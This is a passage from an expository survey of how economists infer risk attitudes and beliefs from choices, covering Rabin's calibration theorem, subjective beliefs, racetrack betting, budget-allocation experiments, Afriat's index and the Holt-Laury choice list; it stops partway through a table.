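The example illustrates a general theorem. Battigalli and his coauthors call an action justifiable if it maximizes expected utility for at least one belief, and they prove that a more risk-averse person has at least as many justifiable actions as a less risk-averse one. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, independently proves a version for games, where beliefs are about what other players will do. In his version, the set of rationalizable strategies, those a player could choose while believing that the others also reason about each other's choices, grows when utility functions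 become more concave and shrinks when they become more convex.

The proof uses a lemma due to Abraham Wald and David Pearce. An action is not justified by any belief if and only if some random mixture of the available actions gives a higher expected utility in every state. In any given state, the action pays a definite sum, while the mixture may still be a gamble. So if a more risk-averse person prefers the mixture in every state, a less risk-averse person does too. Therefore, if the more risk-averse person can't justify an action, the less risk-averse person can't either.

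When the person could hold any belief, one choice can set a lower limit on risk aversion but never an upper limit. If a utility function u fits the choice, every increasing concave transformation of u fits it too. Even if the sure payment in the weather example were 0.01, a sufficiently risk-averse person could still prefer it.

The theorem fails when the belief is fixed. Suppose two people both put the chance of rain at 0.6. One is risk-neutral and bets on rain, because the bet is worth 0.6 to them and the sure payment is worth 1/3. The other has a cube-root utility function, so the sure payment is worth 0.69 to them and they take it. This second person could justify betting on rain only by believing that its probability was at least 0.69. As Battigalli and colleagues point out, greater risk aversion shrinks the set of beliefs that justify the risky acts in this example but never empties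 it. An observer who knows that the belief is 0.6 and sees a bet on rain can infer that u(1/3) ≤ 0.6, which among power functions means relative risk aversion is at most 0.54.

The observer can also get an upper limit on μ* without knowing the belief, if the belief was the same in more than one choice. Suppose an experimenter offers two bets of 10 against 10, one on rain and one on dry weather, and randomly picks which decision counts. Someone who takes both bets has μ ≥ μ* and 1 − μ ≥ μ*, so μ* is at most 1/2, which excludes every strictly concave function. Someone who refuses both has a μ* of at least 1/2, which excludes every strictly convex function. Tests of subjective expected utility in which people divide budgets between states also rely on beliefs staying the same across choices.

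### Choices made as news arrives

De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, extend the theorem to sequences of actions that together determine one final payoff. Their observer sees the sequence and knows the utility function, but doesn't know the person's initial belief or what the person learned along the way, so it is hard to rule out any sequence. For example, a chief executive who invests in a project and pulls out halfway loses money in every state and would have done better never to start, but they may have received good news before investing and bad news afterwards.

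Some sequences of choices rule out risk neutrality whatever the firm believes. For example, a firm can adopt one of two technologies now, or wait and adopt one later. The right technology pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, and waiting multiplies either payoff by a factor δ. A firm that picks at random now gets 4 on average whichever technology is right, while a firm that waits gets at most 5δ. So if δ is below 0.8, a risk-neutral firm would not wait, whatever information it expected to get.

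De Oliveira and Lamba show that a sequence is impossible to justify exactly when a single rule for deviating from it helps in every state and never hurts after any other sequence. The rule can depend on what the person has done so far but not on what they will do later. For the firm, the rule is to pick at random today. If a rule works for a more risk-averse person, it also works for a less risk-averse one, for the same reason as in the single-choice proof. The difference in what the two can justify may be small. To a firm with square-root utility, picking at random today is worth only as much as a certain payoff of about 3.94, so the firm could justify waiting for any δ down to 0.787.

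### Small bets and large ones

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed how much follows from refusing small bets when the odds are known. Suppose a risk-averse person turns down an even chance of gaining 11 dollars or losing 10, and would do so at every level of wealth. Refusing at wealth w means that

u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

Because u is concave, each of the 11 dollars above w is worth at least as much as an extra dollar at w + 11, and each of the 10 dollars below w is worth at most as much as an extra dollar at w − 10. So an extra dollar at w + 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as one at w − 10. The value of an extra dollar therefore falls by at least an eleventh with every 21-dollar increase in wealth.

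That rate of decline compounds quickly. If an extra dollar is worth 1 unit of utility at current wealth, the next 21 dollars are worth at most 21 units, the 21 after that at most 19.1, and so on, so no gain, however large, is worth more than 231 units. Going down, the 21 dollars just below current wealth are worth at least 21 units, the 21 below those at least 23.1, and eight such steps, or 168 dollars, at least 240. The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 168 dollars or gaining any sum. Rabin's tighter bound gives the same result for a loss of only 100 dollars.

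Hardly anyone would turn down a coin toss between losing 100 dollars and gaining a billion, so many economists concluded that expected utility over total wealth can't explain caution about small bets. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to many alternatives to expected utility.

Mark Whitmeyer's paper *Calibrating the Subjective* keeps expected utility and drops the known odds. A risk-averse person refuses a bet with gain α and loss β at some set of wealth levels, and the observer doesn't know their belief. Whitmeyer proves that they must also refuse another bet, with gain α′ and loss β′, at all those wealth levels if and only if

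β′ ≥ β and α′/β′ ≤ α/β.

Refusing one bet implies refusing another only if the other risks at least as large a loss at no better odds. Refusing a bet to win 11 or lose 10 therefore implies refusing one to win 110 or lose 100, but not one to win 111 or lose 100, let alone one to win a billion or lose 100.

To see why these conditions are sufficient, let L be the utility the person gives up by losing β, and G the utility they get by gaining α. The switching belief is L/(L + G). If both stakes become ten times as large, concavity means the loss lowers utility by at least 10L and the gain raises it by at most 10G, so the switching belief can't fall. Reducing the gain then raises the switching belief. A person who was too pessimistic to take the original bet is therefore too pessimistic to take the new one.

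A risk-neutral person who narrowly refuses one bet may accept another with only slightly better odds. For example, one who believes their chance of winning is 0.475 refuses a bet to win 11 or lose 10, but accepts a bet to win 111 or lose 100.

More surprisingly, a person who refuses 11 against 10 might accept 9 against 9, which has worse odds but a smaller loss. In this case, the utility function in Whitmeyer's proof would be linear between −9 and 9 and bend very sharply outside that range. Someone with this function who puts the chance of winning at 0.52 accepts 9 against 9 at their current wealth. The outcomes of 11 against 10 are 21 apart and the linear stretch is only 18 long, so that bet always extends into a sharply curved part. If the curve is sharp enough, the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth.

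Allowing people to hold any belief removes the absurd predictions, but it also allows someone to be pessimistic about a fair coin. An experimenter could check for this by offering the same bet with heads and tails swapped. Suppose the person refuses both versions at every level of wealth, holds the same belief throughout, and has a utility function that doesn't depend on how the coin lands. They must give at least one side a probability of 1/2 or more, and refusing the bet that wins on that side implies Rabin's inequality again. Most people presumably don't care which side of a coin they bet on, so unknown beliefs explain refusals to bet on share prices better than refusals to bet on coin tosses.

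Accepting a bet also implies little when the belief is unknown. A risk-averse person who accepts a bet to win 11 or lose 10 must also be willing to accept one to win 5.5 or lose 5, which is halfway between the first bet and doing nothing. *How to Make an Action Attractive* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that such mixtures are essentially the only other choices an observer can safely predict. Suppose a person prefers act a to act b. An observer can be sure that the person also prefers a third act to b only if the third act pays at least as much, in every state, as some mixture of a and b, and pays more than b in every state where a does. Without the assumption of risk aversion, the third act has to pay at least as much in every state as a itself or as b itself.

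### Fixing a belief in practice

Telling people the odds fixes their beliefs only if they accept those odds. Whitmeyer, following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, questions whether they have to accept them, even in a laboratory. Swapping the winning and losing sides of a coin is a partial check, because someone who believes the coin is fair should be equally willing to bet on either side.

For events without stated odds, an experimenter can elicit the belief by comparing the event with a lottery. One option pays a prize x if it rains, and the other pays x with a stated probability p. The experimenter raises p until the person is indifferent, at which point

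μu(x) + (1 − μ)u(0) = pu(x) + (1 − p)u(0),

so μ = p. The shape of u cancels out, so the method works for any attitude to risk. But it does assume that the prize is worth the same whether or not it rains.

That assumption fails when utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of money depends on which state occurs. Suppose a homeowner puts the chance of a flood at 0.1, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a flood, when she has repairs to pay for. In small bets, she gives a dollar after a flood a weight of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and a dollar without a flood a weight of 0.9. Her neighbour values money equally in both states but puts the chance of a flood at 2/11, or about 0.18. His two weights have the same ratio as hers, so they make the same small bets.

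The problem arises with bets of any size. If an observer doubles utility in one state, halves the weight of that state's probability, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, every comparison between acts stays the same. The observer can therefore identify beliefs from ordinary choice data only by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state, as Tsakas (2026) explains in *Belief Identification by Proxy*.

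If utility depends on the state, choices also reveal less about risk attitudes when the belief is known. The person who started betting 10 against 10 at a probability of 0.6 seemed risk-averse, but could instead have linear utility in each state and value money one and a half times as much in the state where the bet loses. Coins and wheels are useful partly because people have no reason besides the bet to care how they land.

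Tsakas's solution is to add a proxy, a further uncertain event in which the person has no stake once they know the original state. For the homeowner, the proxy might be whether a river gauge upstream gives a high reading. If she already knows whether her house has flooded, the reading makes no difference to what money is worth to her. Bets on the gauge that count only if the house floods therefore reveal how likely she thinks a high reading is, given a flood. Suppose these bets imply a probability of 0.8, and bets that count only if there is no flood imply 0.2.

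If she also accepts official records showing that the gauge reads high in 26 percent of years, her belief π about a flood must satisfy

0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.26,

which gives π = 0.1. The two conditional probabilities have to differ, since otherwise the gauge carries no information about floods. The 26 percent also has to come from outside her bets. If she simply bet on a high reading, her choice would again depend both on how likely she thinks a flood is and on what money would be worth to her after one. Whitmeyer relies on state-dependent utility to keep the belief hidden, and acknowledges that a suitable proxy could reveal it.

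Even when the utility function is the same in every state, a researcher may not have enough data to separate beliefs from utilities. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studies this problem with a statistical model, which it also applies to choices by the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the paper's simulations, choices about uncertain events barely separated beliefs from utilities. Adding lotteries with stated odds makes the utilities identifiable in principle, because beliefs play no part in those choices. But when the total number of choices was held constant, including the lotteries narrowed the range of uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1 percent.

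### Betting on horses

Racetrack bettors stake too much on longshots, the horses with little chance of winning, and too little on favourites. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) sets out two explanations: bettors may know the horses' chances and enjoy risk, or they may misjudge those chances.

Suppose, for illustration, that a favourite with a 1 in 2 chance returns 1.90 dollars for each dollar staked, and a longshot with a 1 in 100 chance returns 80 dollars. The average returns are 95 cents and 80 cents. If bettors are nevertheless willing to back both horses, and they know the odds, then with u(0) = 0 we need

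0.01u(80) = 0.5u(1.90).

So 80 dollars must have 50 times the utility of 1.90, although it is only 42 times as much money. A slightly convex utility function, about x^1.05, fits this. But so does a linear one, if bettors are right about the favourite and think the longshot's chance is 1.19 percent instead of 1 percent. Adding more horses doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, since an observer can always match the returns by choosing a misjudged probability for each true one.

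Snowberg and Wolfers separate the two explanations by looking at compound bets. An exacta requires the bettor to name the first two horses in order, a quinella the first two in either order, and a trifecta the first three in order. Once both explanations are made to fit the simple bets on a winner, they can make different predictions about the compound bets.

Continuing the example, suppose a horse with a 1 in 10 chance of winning returns 8.85 dollars. This return fits both the same convex function and a risk-neutral bettor who puts the chance at 10.7 percent. Now take an exacta in which the first horse has a 1 in 10 chance of winning and, if it wins, the second has a 1 in 10 chance of finishing next. Someone who knows the odds and enjoys risk treats this like any other 1 in 100 chance and will bet if it returns 80 dollars. A risk-neutral bettor who misjudges both steps multiplies 10.7 percent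 by itself to get 1.15 percent, and needs a return of about 82 dollars.

The gap is small in this example, so a test needs many races. Snowberg and Wolfers used a large new dataset and found that misjudged probabilities explain the bets better than a love of risk does. Convex utility functions inferred from bets on winners alone, assuming that bettors know the odds, are therefore probably wrong. But the comparison depends on how people think about compound bets. If bettors misjudged the exacta as a single 1 in 100 event, they would put its chance at 1.19 percent and need only 80 dollars, like the bettors who enjoy risk. Some bettors may also know the odds but give small probabilities extra weight when they choose, as prospect theory assumes.

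## Dividing a budget between uncertain states

A racetrack bettor can only take a bet at the posted odds or leave it. An experimenter can learn more by announcing the probability of each state and letting people decide how much to receive in each. In a 2007 experiment by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues, each participant had a budget to spend on two claims. One paid a token if state 1 occurred and the other paid a token if state 2 occurred. The prices changed from round to round. A computer displayed the affordable combinations as a line, and the participant clicked on one.

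Polisson and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, report that 93 Berkeley undergraduates each made 50 such choices. The two states were equally likely for 47 of the students and had probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for the other 46. In 2014 Choi and a different team gave 25 budgets, with equally likely states, to 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel. Each person faced the same known odds in every round, so their beliefs were fixed across all their choices.

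### What one division reveals

Suppose a person buys amounts x₁ and x₂ at prices p₁ and p₂, and the states have probabilities π₁ and π₂. Spending one more unit of money on claim 1 buys 1/p₁ more tokens in state 1, which raises expected utility by about π₁u′(x₁)/p₁. For claim 2 the gain is π₂u′(x₂)/p₂. If the person holds some of both claims and has divided the budget as well as possible, the two gains must be equal, since otherwise it would pay to move money from one claim to the other. Writing λ for the common gain, we get the first-order condition

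u′(xₛ) = λpₛ/πₛ for each state s.

If the person buys none of a claim, the condition weakens to u′(0) ≤ λpₛ/πₛ, because they can't move money out of a claim they don't hold. The ratio pₛ/πₛ is the claim's adjusted price, meaning its price per unit of probability. When u is concave, any division that meets these conditions is optimal.

A person has a budget of 40 to divide between two equally likely states, and tokens cost 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. If they buy 20 tokens in state 1 and 10 in state 2, or (20, 10), then u′(10) = 2u′(20), which rules out every linear or convex u. Relative risk aversion is the rate at which ln u′ falls as ln x rises. Between x = 10 and x = 20, ln u′ falls by ln 2 and ln x rises by ln 2, so relative risk aversion averages 1 over that range. A person with logarithmic utility would make this choice. Someone with constant relative risk aversion of 1/2 would choose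 about (26.7, 6.7), and someone with constant relative risk aversion of 5 would choose about (14.6, 12.7).

Like a statement of indifference, this choice gives the observer an equation. The equation fixes only the average relative risk aversion between 10 and 20, so a concave u that satisfies it can have any relative risk aversion at amounts below 10 or above 20.

If the person spends everything on the cheaper claim and picks (40, 0), the choice fits a linear u, any convex u, and any concave u with u′(0) ≤ 2u′(40). How much risk aversion this allows depends on what other money the person has. A power function with positive relative risk aversion has infinite slope at zero, so it can't fit if the tokens are all the person owns. If the person has another 100, the condition becomes u′(100) ≤ 2u′(140), and a power function fits with relative risk aversion up to about 2.06.

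Equal division, with 13.3 tokens in each state, is at the other extreme. A smooth u has only one slope at 13.3, so it can't satisfy both first-order conditions. Polisson and colleagues point out that a concave u can fit this choice if it has a kink at 13.3, where the slope just below must be at least twice the slope just above. To fit 25 equal divisions at different amounts, all with a price ratio of 2, u would need 25 kinks, and its slope would fall by a factor of at least 2^25, or about 34 million, across them. Rank-dependent utility, which can give extra weight to the worse outcome, explains equal division without any kinks in u. Allowing kinks also weakens the conclusion about (20, 10), because a u with slope 3 up to 10 and slope 1 above it leads to the same choice even though it is straight between 10 and 20.

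Finally, some divisions fit no increasing u. If the states are equally likely, a person who picks (10, 15) for 40 could have had the same lottery for 35 by picking (15, 10).

### Several budgets at once

The value of an extra unit of money, λ, differs from budget to budget and the observer doesn't see it, but choices from different budgets can still conflict. Suppose the person who chose (20, 10) later has 42 to spend at prices of 1 and 1.5, and chooses (30, 8). Each choice alone fits some concave u, but no concave u fits both. The first requires marginal utility at 10 to be twice that at 20. Under a concave u, marginal utility never rises as the amount increases, so marginal utility at 8 must be at least twice that at 30. The second choice requires it to be only 1.5 times as high.

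Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, turn this reasoning into a general test that doesn't involve the unknown λs. For any two budgets i and j, they take every pair of amounts in which the one bought in i is larger than the one bought in j, divide the adjusted price of the first by that of the second, and keep the largest ratio. They then multiply these largest ratios along each cycle of budgets, meaning a sequence that ends where it started. A strictly concave u rationalizes the data exactly when the product is below 1 for every cycle.

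The condition is necessary because a strictly concave u has lower marginal utility at the larger of two amounts. By the first-order condition, λ times the adjusted price is therefore lower for the larger amount. Multiplying these inequalities around a cycle cancels every λ, so the ratios of the larger amount's adjusted price to the smaller amount's must have a product below 1. In the example, the ratio is 4/3 going from the first budget to the second (the 10 and the 8 have adjusted prices of 4 and 3) and 1 going back (the 30 and the 20 both have an adjusted price of 2). Their product is 4/3, so the data fail the condition.

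With a single budget, the test requires people to buy less of a claim the higher its adjusted price, a rule that Kubler and colleagues credit to Hal Varian. Their own test also works when the odds change between budgets. They argue for varying the odds because constant odds can conceal a failure of expected utility. In their example, a person's u changes with the probabilities, but the person's choices look like expected utility maximization at any one set of odds, and the failure can be detected only when the odds change.

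If the observer doesn't know the person's belief, a single budget reveals much less. The choice of (20, 10) then implies only that u′(10) is 2π₁/π₂ times u′(20). Average relative risk aversion between 10 and 20 is 0 if the person gives state 1 a probability of 1/3, 1 if they give it 1/2, and 2 if they give it 2/3. Even (10, 15) need not be a mistake, since the person may think state 2 is more likely. A second budget with the prices reversed can reveal the belief. If the person picks (10, 20) when the prices are 2 and 1, u′(10)/u′(20) must equal both 2π₁/π₂ and 2π₂/π₁, so they must consider the states equally likely.

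Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the general test for unknown beliefs in 2015. Echenique presents it in his survey as a restriction on lists of pairs of amounts, where the first amount in each pair is the larger. Each budget must supply as many first amounts as second amounts, and so must each state. A concave u and some fixed belief rationalize the data exactly when, for every such list, the product of the first amounts' prices is no higher than the product of the second amounts' prices. Balancing the budgets cancels the λs, and balancing the states cancels the beliefs. The choices of (20, 10) and (30, 8) also fail this test. The pairs 10 and 8 (both in state 2) and 30 and 20 (both in state 1) form a balanced list, but the product of the prices is 2 for the first amounts and 1.5 for the second. So no single belief held both times can reconcile these choices with a concave u.

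Both tests assume a concave u, so they test expected utility and risk aversion together. A person who maximizes expected utility but likes risk can fail them. Suppose the states have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, the prices are 1 and 1.5, and the budget is 30. Someone with utility x² chooses a 1/3 chance of 30 over a 2/3 chance of 20, even though the first has the lower mean, and no concave or linear u fits that choice.

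When the states are equally likely, a person with any convex u spends the whole budget on the cheaper claim, as does a person with a linear u. The 2014 experiment used only equally likely states, so it can't distinguish a risk-seeking participant from a risk-neutral one.

### Testing without concavity

An observer testing expected utility on its own has to compare the chosen division with every other point on the budget line, because the first-order condition no longer guarantees an optimum. Polisson and colleagues reduce this to a finite problem with what they call the lattice method. The observer lists zero and every amount the person ever chose in any state, and then checks whether some increasing u, defined only on those amounts, makes each choice at least as good as every affordable combination of listed amounts, and strictly better than those that don't use up the budget. If so, an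 increasing u exists that rationalizes the original choices too.

For (20, 10) and (30, 8), the listed amounts are 0, 8, 10, 20 and 30. After discarding combinations that give less than another affordable one, and one comparison that any increasing u satisfies, two conditions remain:

u(20) + u(10) > u(30) + u(0),
u(30) + u(8) > u(20) + u(10).

Utilities of 0, 8, 9, 13 and 16 satisfy both. If u stays flat between the listed amounts and jumps at each of them, any affordable division is worth exactly as much as the one obtained by rounding both amounts down to listed ones. The rounded division is also affordable, so these few comparisons are enough. Polisson and colleagues prove that a continuous, strictly increasing function can replace this step function.

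So the two choices that ruled out every concave u are consistent with expected utility. The step-like function that explains them is not very plausible, and the test is easy to pass with only two budgets but far harder with 50. Polisson and colleagues also have a version of the test for concave u, which joins the listed amounts with straight lines and adds comparisons along each budget line.

Hardly anyone passes such tests exactly. Of the 93 Berkeley students, two made choices that fit expected utility with an increasing u, and none made choices that fit it with a concave u. Polisson and colleagues therefore use an index that Sydney Afriat proposed in the 1970s. They shrink all of a person's budgets by the same proportion, keeping the chosen divisions available. The person's score is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which their choices pass. A score of 0.9 means that some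 utility function ranks each choice at least as high as anything that costs up to 90 percent of the budget.

| Model | Equal odds, score of at least 0.9 | Equal odds, at least 0.95 | Unequal odds, at least 0.9 | Unequal odds, at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any consistent ranking of divisions | 81% | 68% | 80% | 63% |
| Expected utility, increasing u | 64% | 38% | 39% | 26% |
| Expected utility, concave u | 49% | 21% | 24% | 11% |

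Over both groups, 48 students fitted expected utility at the 0.9 threshold, 14 of them only with a u that isn't concave everywhere. At 0.95, 30 fitted, 15 of them only with such a u. A researcher who used only the joint tests would have counted the students who needed a non-concave u as violating expected utility. Their choices don't establish that they like risk, since a u that can bend both ways can also fit some mistakes. But it can't fit every set of choices. Polisson and colleagues generated random choices that respected first-order stochastic dominance to within the same threshold, and with unequal odds practically none of them fitted expected utility. With equal odds, 13 percent did at the 0.9 threshold and 1 percent at 0.95.

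Assuming concavity also yields definite predictions about many more choices. Polisson and colleagues used the budget choices of 207 people, most of them undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, to try to predict which of two lotteries each person would choose in nine further questions. They used rank-dependent utility, which includes expected utility as a special case. Without concavity, they could make a definite prediction in 78 of 1,863 cases, and 62 percent of those predictions were right. With concavity, they could make one in 949 cases, and 53 percent were right. These cases were unusually hard because the experiment's designers had chosen lotteries on which two estimation methods disagreed.

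### Misperceived prices

Shrinking the budgets measures how much money a person's inconsistency could have cost them. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, instead measure how badly the person would have to misjudge the odds. They keep a concave u and let the belief vary from budget to budget, as long as the odds between any two states are never wrong by more than a factor of 1 + e. The smallest e that makes the data fit measures the distance from expected utility with risk aversion. The observer can attribute the errors to beliefs, to prices or to random shifts in the value of money in each state and get the same e, because all three multiply the same ratio in the first-order condition.

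For (20, 10) and (30, 8), the smallest e is about 0.155. If the person saw the price ratios of 2 and 1.5 both as 1.73, a concave u with constant slope from 8 to 10 and from 20 to 30 would explain both choices.

The two measures can differ sharply. Suppose that, with equally likely states and prices of 1 and 2, a person who wants to avoid risk clicks on (13, 13.5) instead of an exactly equal division, and so buys slightly more of the expensive claim. Swapping the amounts would have saved only 0.5 from a budget of 40, so the budget needs to shrink by just 1.25 percent. But e has to be 1, because a risk-averse person would buy more of the expensive claim only if they thought state 2 was at least twice as likely as state 1. Echenique and colleagues show the choices of a real participant whose divisions are all close to equal. This person's Afriat index for expected utility is 1, but their e is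 large. A careless click near equal division seems a better explanation than a serious misreading of prices, so in such cases a high e is weak evidence against strong risk aversion.

Echenique and colleagues applied their measure to the 2014 Dutch data and to two American panels that faced similar budgets, 3,724 people in all. Five people's choices fitted expected utility with a concave u exactly. The median e in the Dutch data was 2.73. To fit the theory, the typical participant would have to treat a fair coin as if one side had a 79 percent chance in at least one of the 25 rounds. That figure depends on a person's worst choices, but the main patterns survived when the researchers dropped one or two choices per person. Whether they can reject expected utility with risk aversion depends on how much they assume people misread prices. Under the assumptions least favourable to the theory, they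 rejected it for 30 percent of the Dutch participants and for 11 and 21 percent of those in the two American panels.

They also found that about 76 percent of participants never spent the whole budget on one claim, and only 2 percent did so in more than half of the rounds. When the odds are equal and the prices differ, every linear or convex u implies spending the whole budget on one claim. If participants could click on the end of the line when they meant to, neither risk neutrality nor risk seeking can explain any of the choices made by about three quarters of them. Echenique and colleagues conclude that assuming risk aversion isn't too restrictive for these data. But a choice between the ends of the line rules out only a u that is linear or convex throughout. The u could still be partly convex, like the functions needed to explain the choices of some of the Berkeley students.

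### The narrowest range of relative risk aversion

Many researchers would then estimate a single coefficient of relative risk aversion for each person, which assumes that the coefficient is the same at every level of wealth. In *Bounding risk aversion*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026) ask how much the coefficient has to vary for a concave utility function u to fit the choices.

On a graph of ln u′(x) against ln x, the slope at each point is −R(x). The first-order condition implies that the height of the graph at a chosen amount is ln λ + ln(p/π). A single budget therefore gives one point for each state, with all the points shifted vertically by the same unknown amount, ln λ.

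In an example adapted from theirs, a person divides one budget among three states. The logarithms of the three amounts are 1, 2 and 3 (so the amounts are about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1), and the logarithms of the adjusted prices are 4, 3.5 and 2.5. The log price falls by 0.5 between the lower two amounts and by 1 between the upper two, so relative risk aversion, R, averages 0.5 over the first interval and 1 over the second. The narrowest range that could cover every value of R is therefore 0.5 to 1. A smooth u can come arbitrarily close to that range but can't match it exactly, because R would have to jump at the middle amount.

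With several budgets, each has its own unknown shift δ, equal to ln λ. For every pair of chosen amounts x < x′, with prices p and p′, probabilities π and π′, and shifts δ and δ′, the bounds ρ_L and ρ_U must satisfy

ρ_L ln(x′/x) ≤ [δ + ln(p/π)] − [δ′ + ln(p′/π′)] ≤ ρ_U ln(x′/x).

When two amounts are equal, the expression in the middle must be zero. Demuynck and Hjertstrand choose the shifts and the bounds to minimize the width ρ_U − ρ_L, with ρ_L no lower than zero. All the constraints are linear, so a computer can solve the problem quickly. The minimum width is zero exactly when a utility function u with constant relative risk aversion rationalizes the data.

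The program finds the narrowest range of R that can explain the choices, and the full set of possible values is usually much wider. For the single choice of (20, 10), the program gives a range from 1 to 1. But a function with R = 0 from 10 to about 14.1 and R = 2 from there to 20 also has the right average, and above 20 R could be 10. Because of the restriction on ρ_L, the program can never find risk seeking.

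To apply the method to the 2014 Dutch data, Demuynck and Hjertstrand had to allow for errors, which they modeled as misperceived prices. They minimized a weighted sum of the width of the range and the squared errors in log prices. The results depend heavily on the weight given to the width.

| Weight on a narrow range | Median lower end | Median upper end | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
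| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The narrow ranges in the bottom rows partly reflect the weight, since the program can always narrow the range by allowing larger errors. The upper end for the median person falls from 1.18 to 0.32 even though their choices are the same. The average price error, however, rises only from about 21 percent with almost no weight on the width to 28 percent with almost all the weight on it. Allowing relative risk aversion to vary therefore improves the fit only modestly, which favours the simple power function. But errors of 21 percent are already large, and no concave u fits the choices without them.

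Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that their values are low compared with the 2 or more that economists usually assume when calibrating models. However, these calculations treat the tokens as all the money a person has, which makes the comparison less informative. If someone who picks (20, 10) has another 1,000 and takes it into account, the same choice implies relative risk aversion of about 70 between 1,010 and 1,020. About a tenth of participants have ranges very close to zero when the weight is 0.9, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret as risk neutrality, although with equally likely states some of them could just as well be risk-seeking.

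The method also works when the observer doesn't know the belief, as long as it stays the same across budgets. The logarithm of each state's probability becomes one more unknown, and the problem remains linear.

### From equal division to the cheapest claim

In 2014, David Ahn and colleagues asked 154 people to divide 50 budgets among three claims, each of which paid out in one of three states. Participants knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3, but knew only that the probabilities of states 1 and 3 added up to 2/3. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the choices in *Ever since Ellsberg* using Afriat's index, with equal probabilities as the natural belief. Nobody fitted expected utility exactly, and 28.6 percent scored above 0.9 on the index.

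Some participants followed simple rules. One bought nearly equal amounts of all three claims whatever the prices, and scored 0.965 for expected utility. Dembo and colleagues describe this as infinite risk aversion. Another, who scored 0.994, put everything into the cheapest claim with a few exceptions. Dembo and colleagues interpret this as risk neutrality, although any convex u would lead to the same choices if the person considered the states equally likely. A third, who scored 0.991, spent the same amount of money on each claim, as someone with logarithmic utility and equal beliefs would. The behaviour of these three people closely fits relative risk aversion of practically infinity, zero and one, respectively.

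The known odds of state 2 help to distinguish risk aversion from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of depending on unknown odds. One participant bought nearly equal amounts of the claims on states 1 and 3 but a different amount of the claim on state 2. Extreme risk aversion could explain the similar amounts for states 1 and 3, but it would have led the participant to equalize all three. Dembo and colleagues attribute the pattern to ambiguity aversion. Expected utility scores 0.660 for this person, compared with 0.852 for a model that can give extra weight to the worse of the two uncertain outcomes.

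## How much data recovers a utility function, and what random error does

Even 50 budget choices can be consistent with a wide range of utility functions. If the subject never makes a mistake, an observer who chooses the questions can narrow the range much faster. The odds are known throughout this section, so only the utility function u is in doubt.

### Bisection

Set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. In the fractile method described earlier, the observer asks the person for the certainty equivalent of one 50-50 gamble in the first round, two in the second, four in the third, and so on. Each round halves the gaps in utility between the known sums. After k rounds the person has answered 2^k − 1 questions, and the observer knows u at 2^k + 1 sums, counting 0 and 100.

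Between two neighbouring sums, u can follow any increasing path but rises by only 1/2^k in total. Any two functions that fit all the answers therefore differ by less than 1/2^k everywhere between 0 and 100. Seven rounds, or 127 questions, determine u to within 0.8 percent of its range.

The answers also test whether u is concave. A person with the square-root function answers 25, 6.25 and 56.25 in the first two rounds, which divide the range from 0 to 100 into gaps of 6.25, 18.75, 31.25 and 43.75. Each gap represents the same gain in utility, so a concave function fits if and only if the gaps never get narrower as the sums increase. If the person had answered 70 instead of 56.25, the last two gaps would have been 45 and 30, so no concave function would have fitted.

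Assuming concavity tightens the bounds. Without this assumption, we know only that u(40) lies between 0.5 and 0.75 after two rounds. Between two neighbouring known points, a concave function can't fall below the straight line joining them or rise above the extended lines from the intervals on either side. This narrows the range to between 0.62 and 0.66, which contains the true value of 0.63.

Local curvature is much harder to learn. A function that joins the known points with straight lines fits every answer. Someone with this function is indifferent between a sure 40 and a coin toss between 30 and 50, while someone with the true square-root function would give up about 0.6 to avoid the toss. More rounds shorten the straight pieces but never eliminate them, so at every stage some function that fits has relative risk aversion of 0 at almost every sum, although the true figure is 1/2 everywhere.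 For concave functions, average relative risk aversion over a wide interval does converge as rounds are added, because the slopes at the two ends of the interval converge.

Questions about sums up to 100 also reveal little about u above 100. Suppose the observer has completed infinitely many rounds with the square-root person and wants to predict their certainty equivalent for a coin toss between 0 and 200. If u is concave, its slope above 100 can't exceed its slope at 100, so u(200) lies between 1 and 1.5, and the certainty equivalent could be anything from 25 to 56.25. If u need not be concave, the certainty equivalent could be anything from 25 to almost 200, since u might rise steeply just before 200.

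### Ten choices from Holt and Laury

In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a list of ten choices that became a standard tool for measuring risk aversion. In each row, option A pays $2.00 with probability p and $1.60 otherwise, while option B pays $3.85 with probability p and $0.10 otherwise. The probability p rises from 0.1 in the first row to 1 in the last. People usually start with A and switch to B further down the list.

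With u(0.10) = 0 and u(3.85) = 1, there are two unknowns, u(1.60) and u(2.00). The person prefers A as long as

p/(1 − p) ≤ u(1.60) / (1 − u(2.00)).

The list therefore reveals only the ratio on the right, to within a range, because the person switches somewhere between two rows. The ratio is 1.50/1.85, or 0.81, for a linear function, at least 0.81 for a concave function, and at most 0.81 for a convex one.

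| Rows in which the person picks A | Range of the ratio | Relative risk aversion, if u is a power function | Risk attitudes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 to 0.67 | −0.49 to −0.14 | risk-seeking |
| 4 | 0.67 to 1 | −0.14 to 0.15 | all three |
| 5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | risk-averse |
| 6 | 1.5 to 2.33 | 0.41 to 0.68 | risk-averse |

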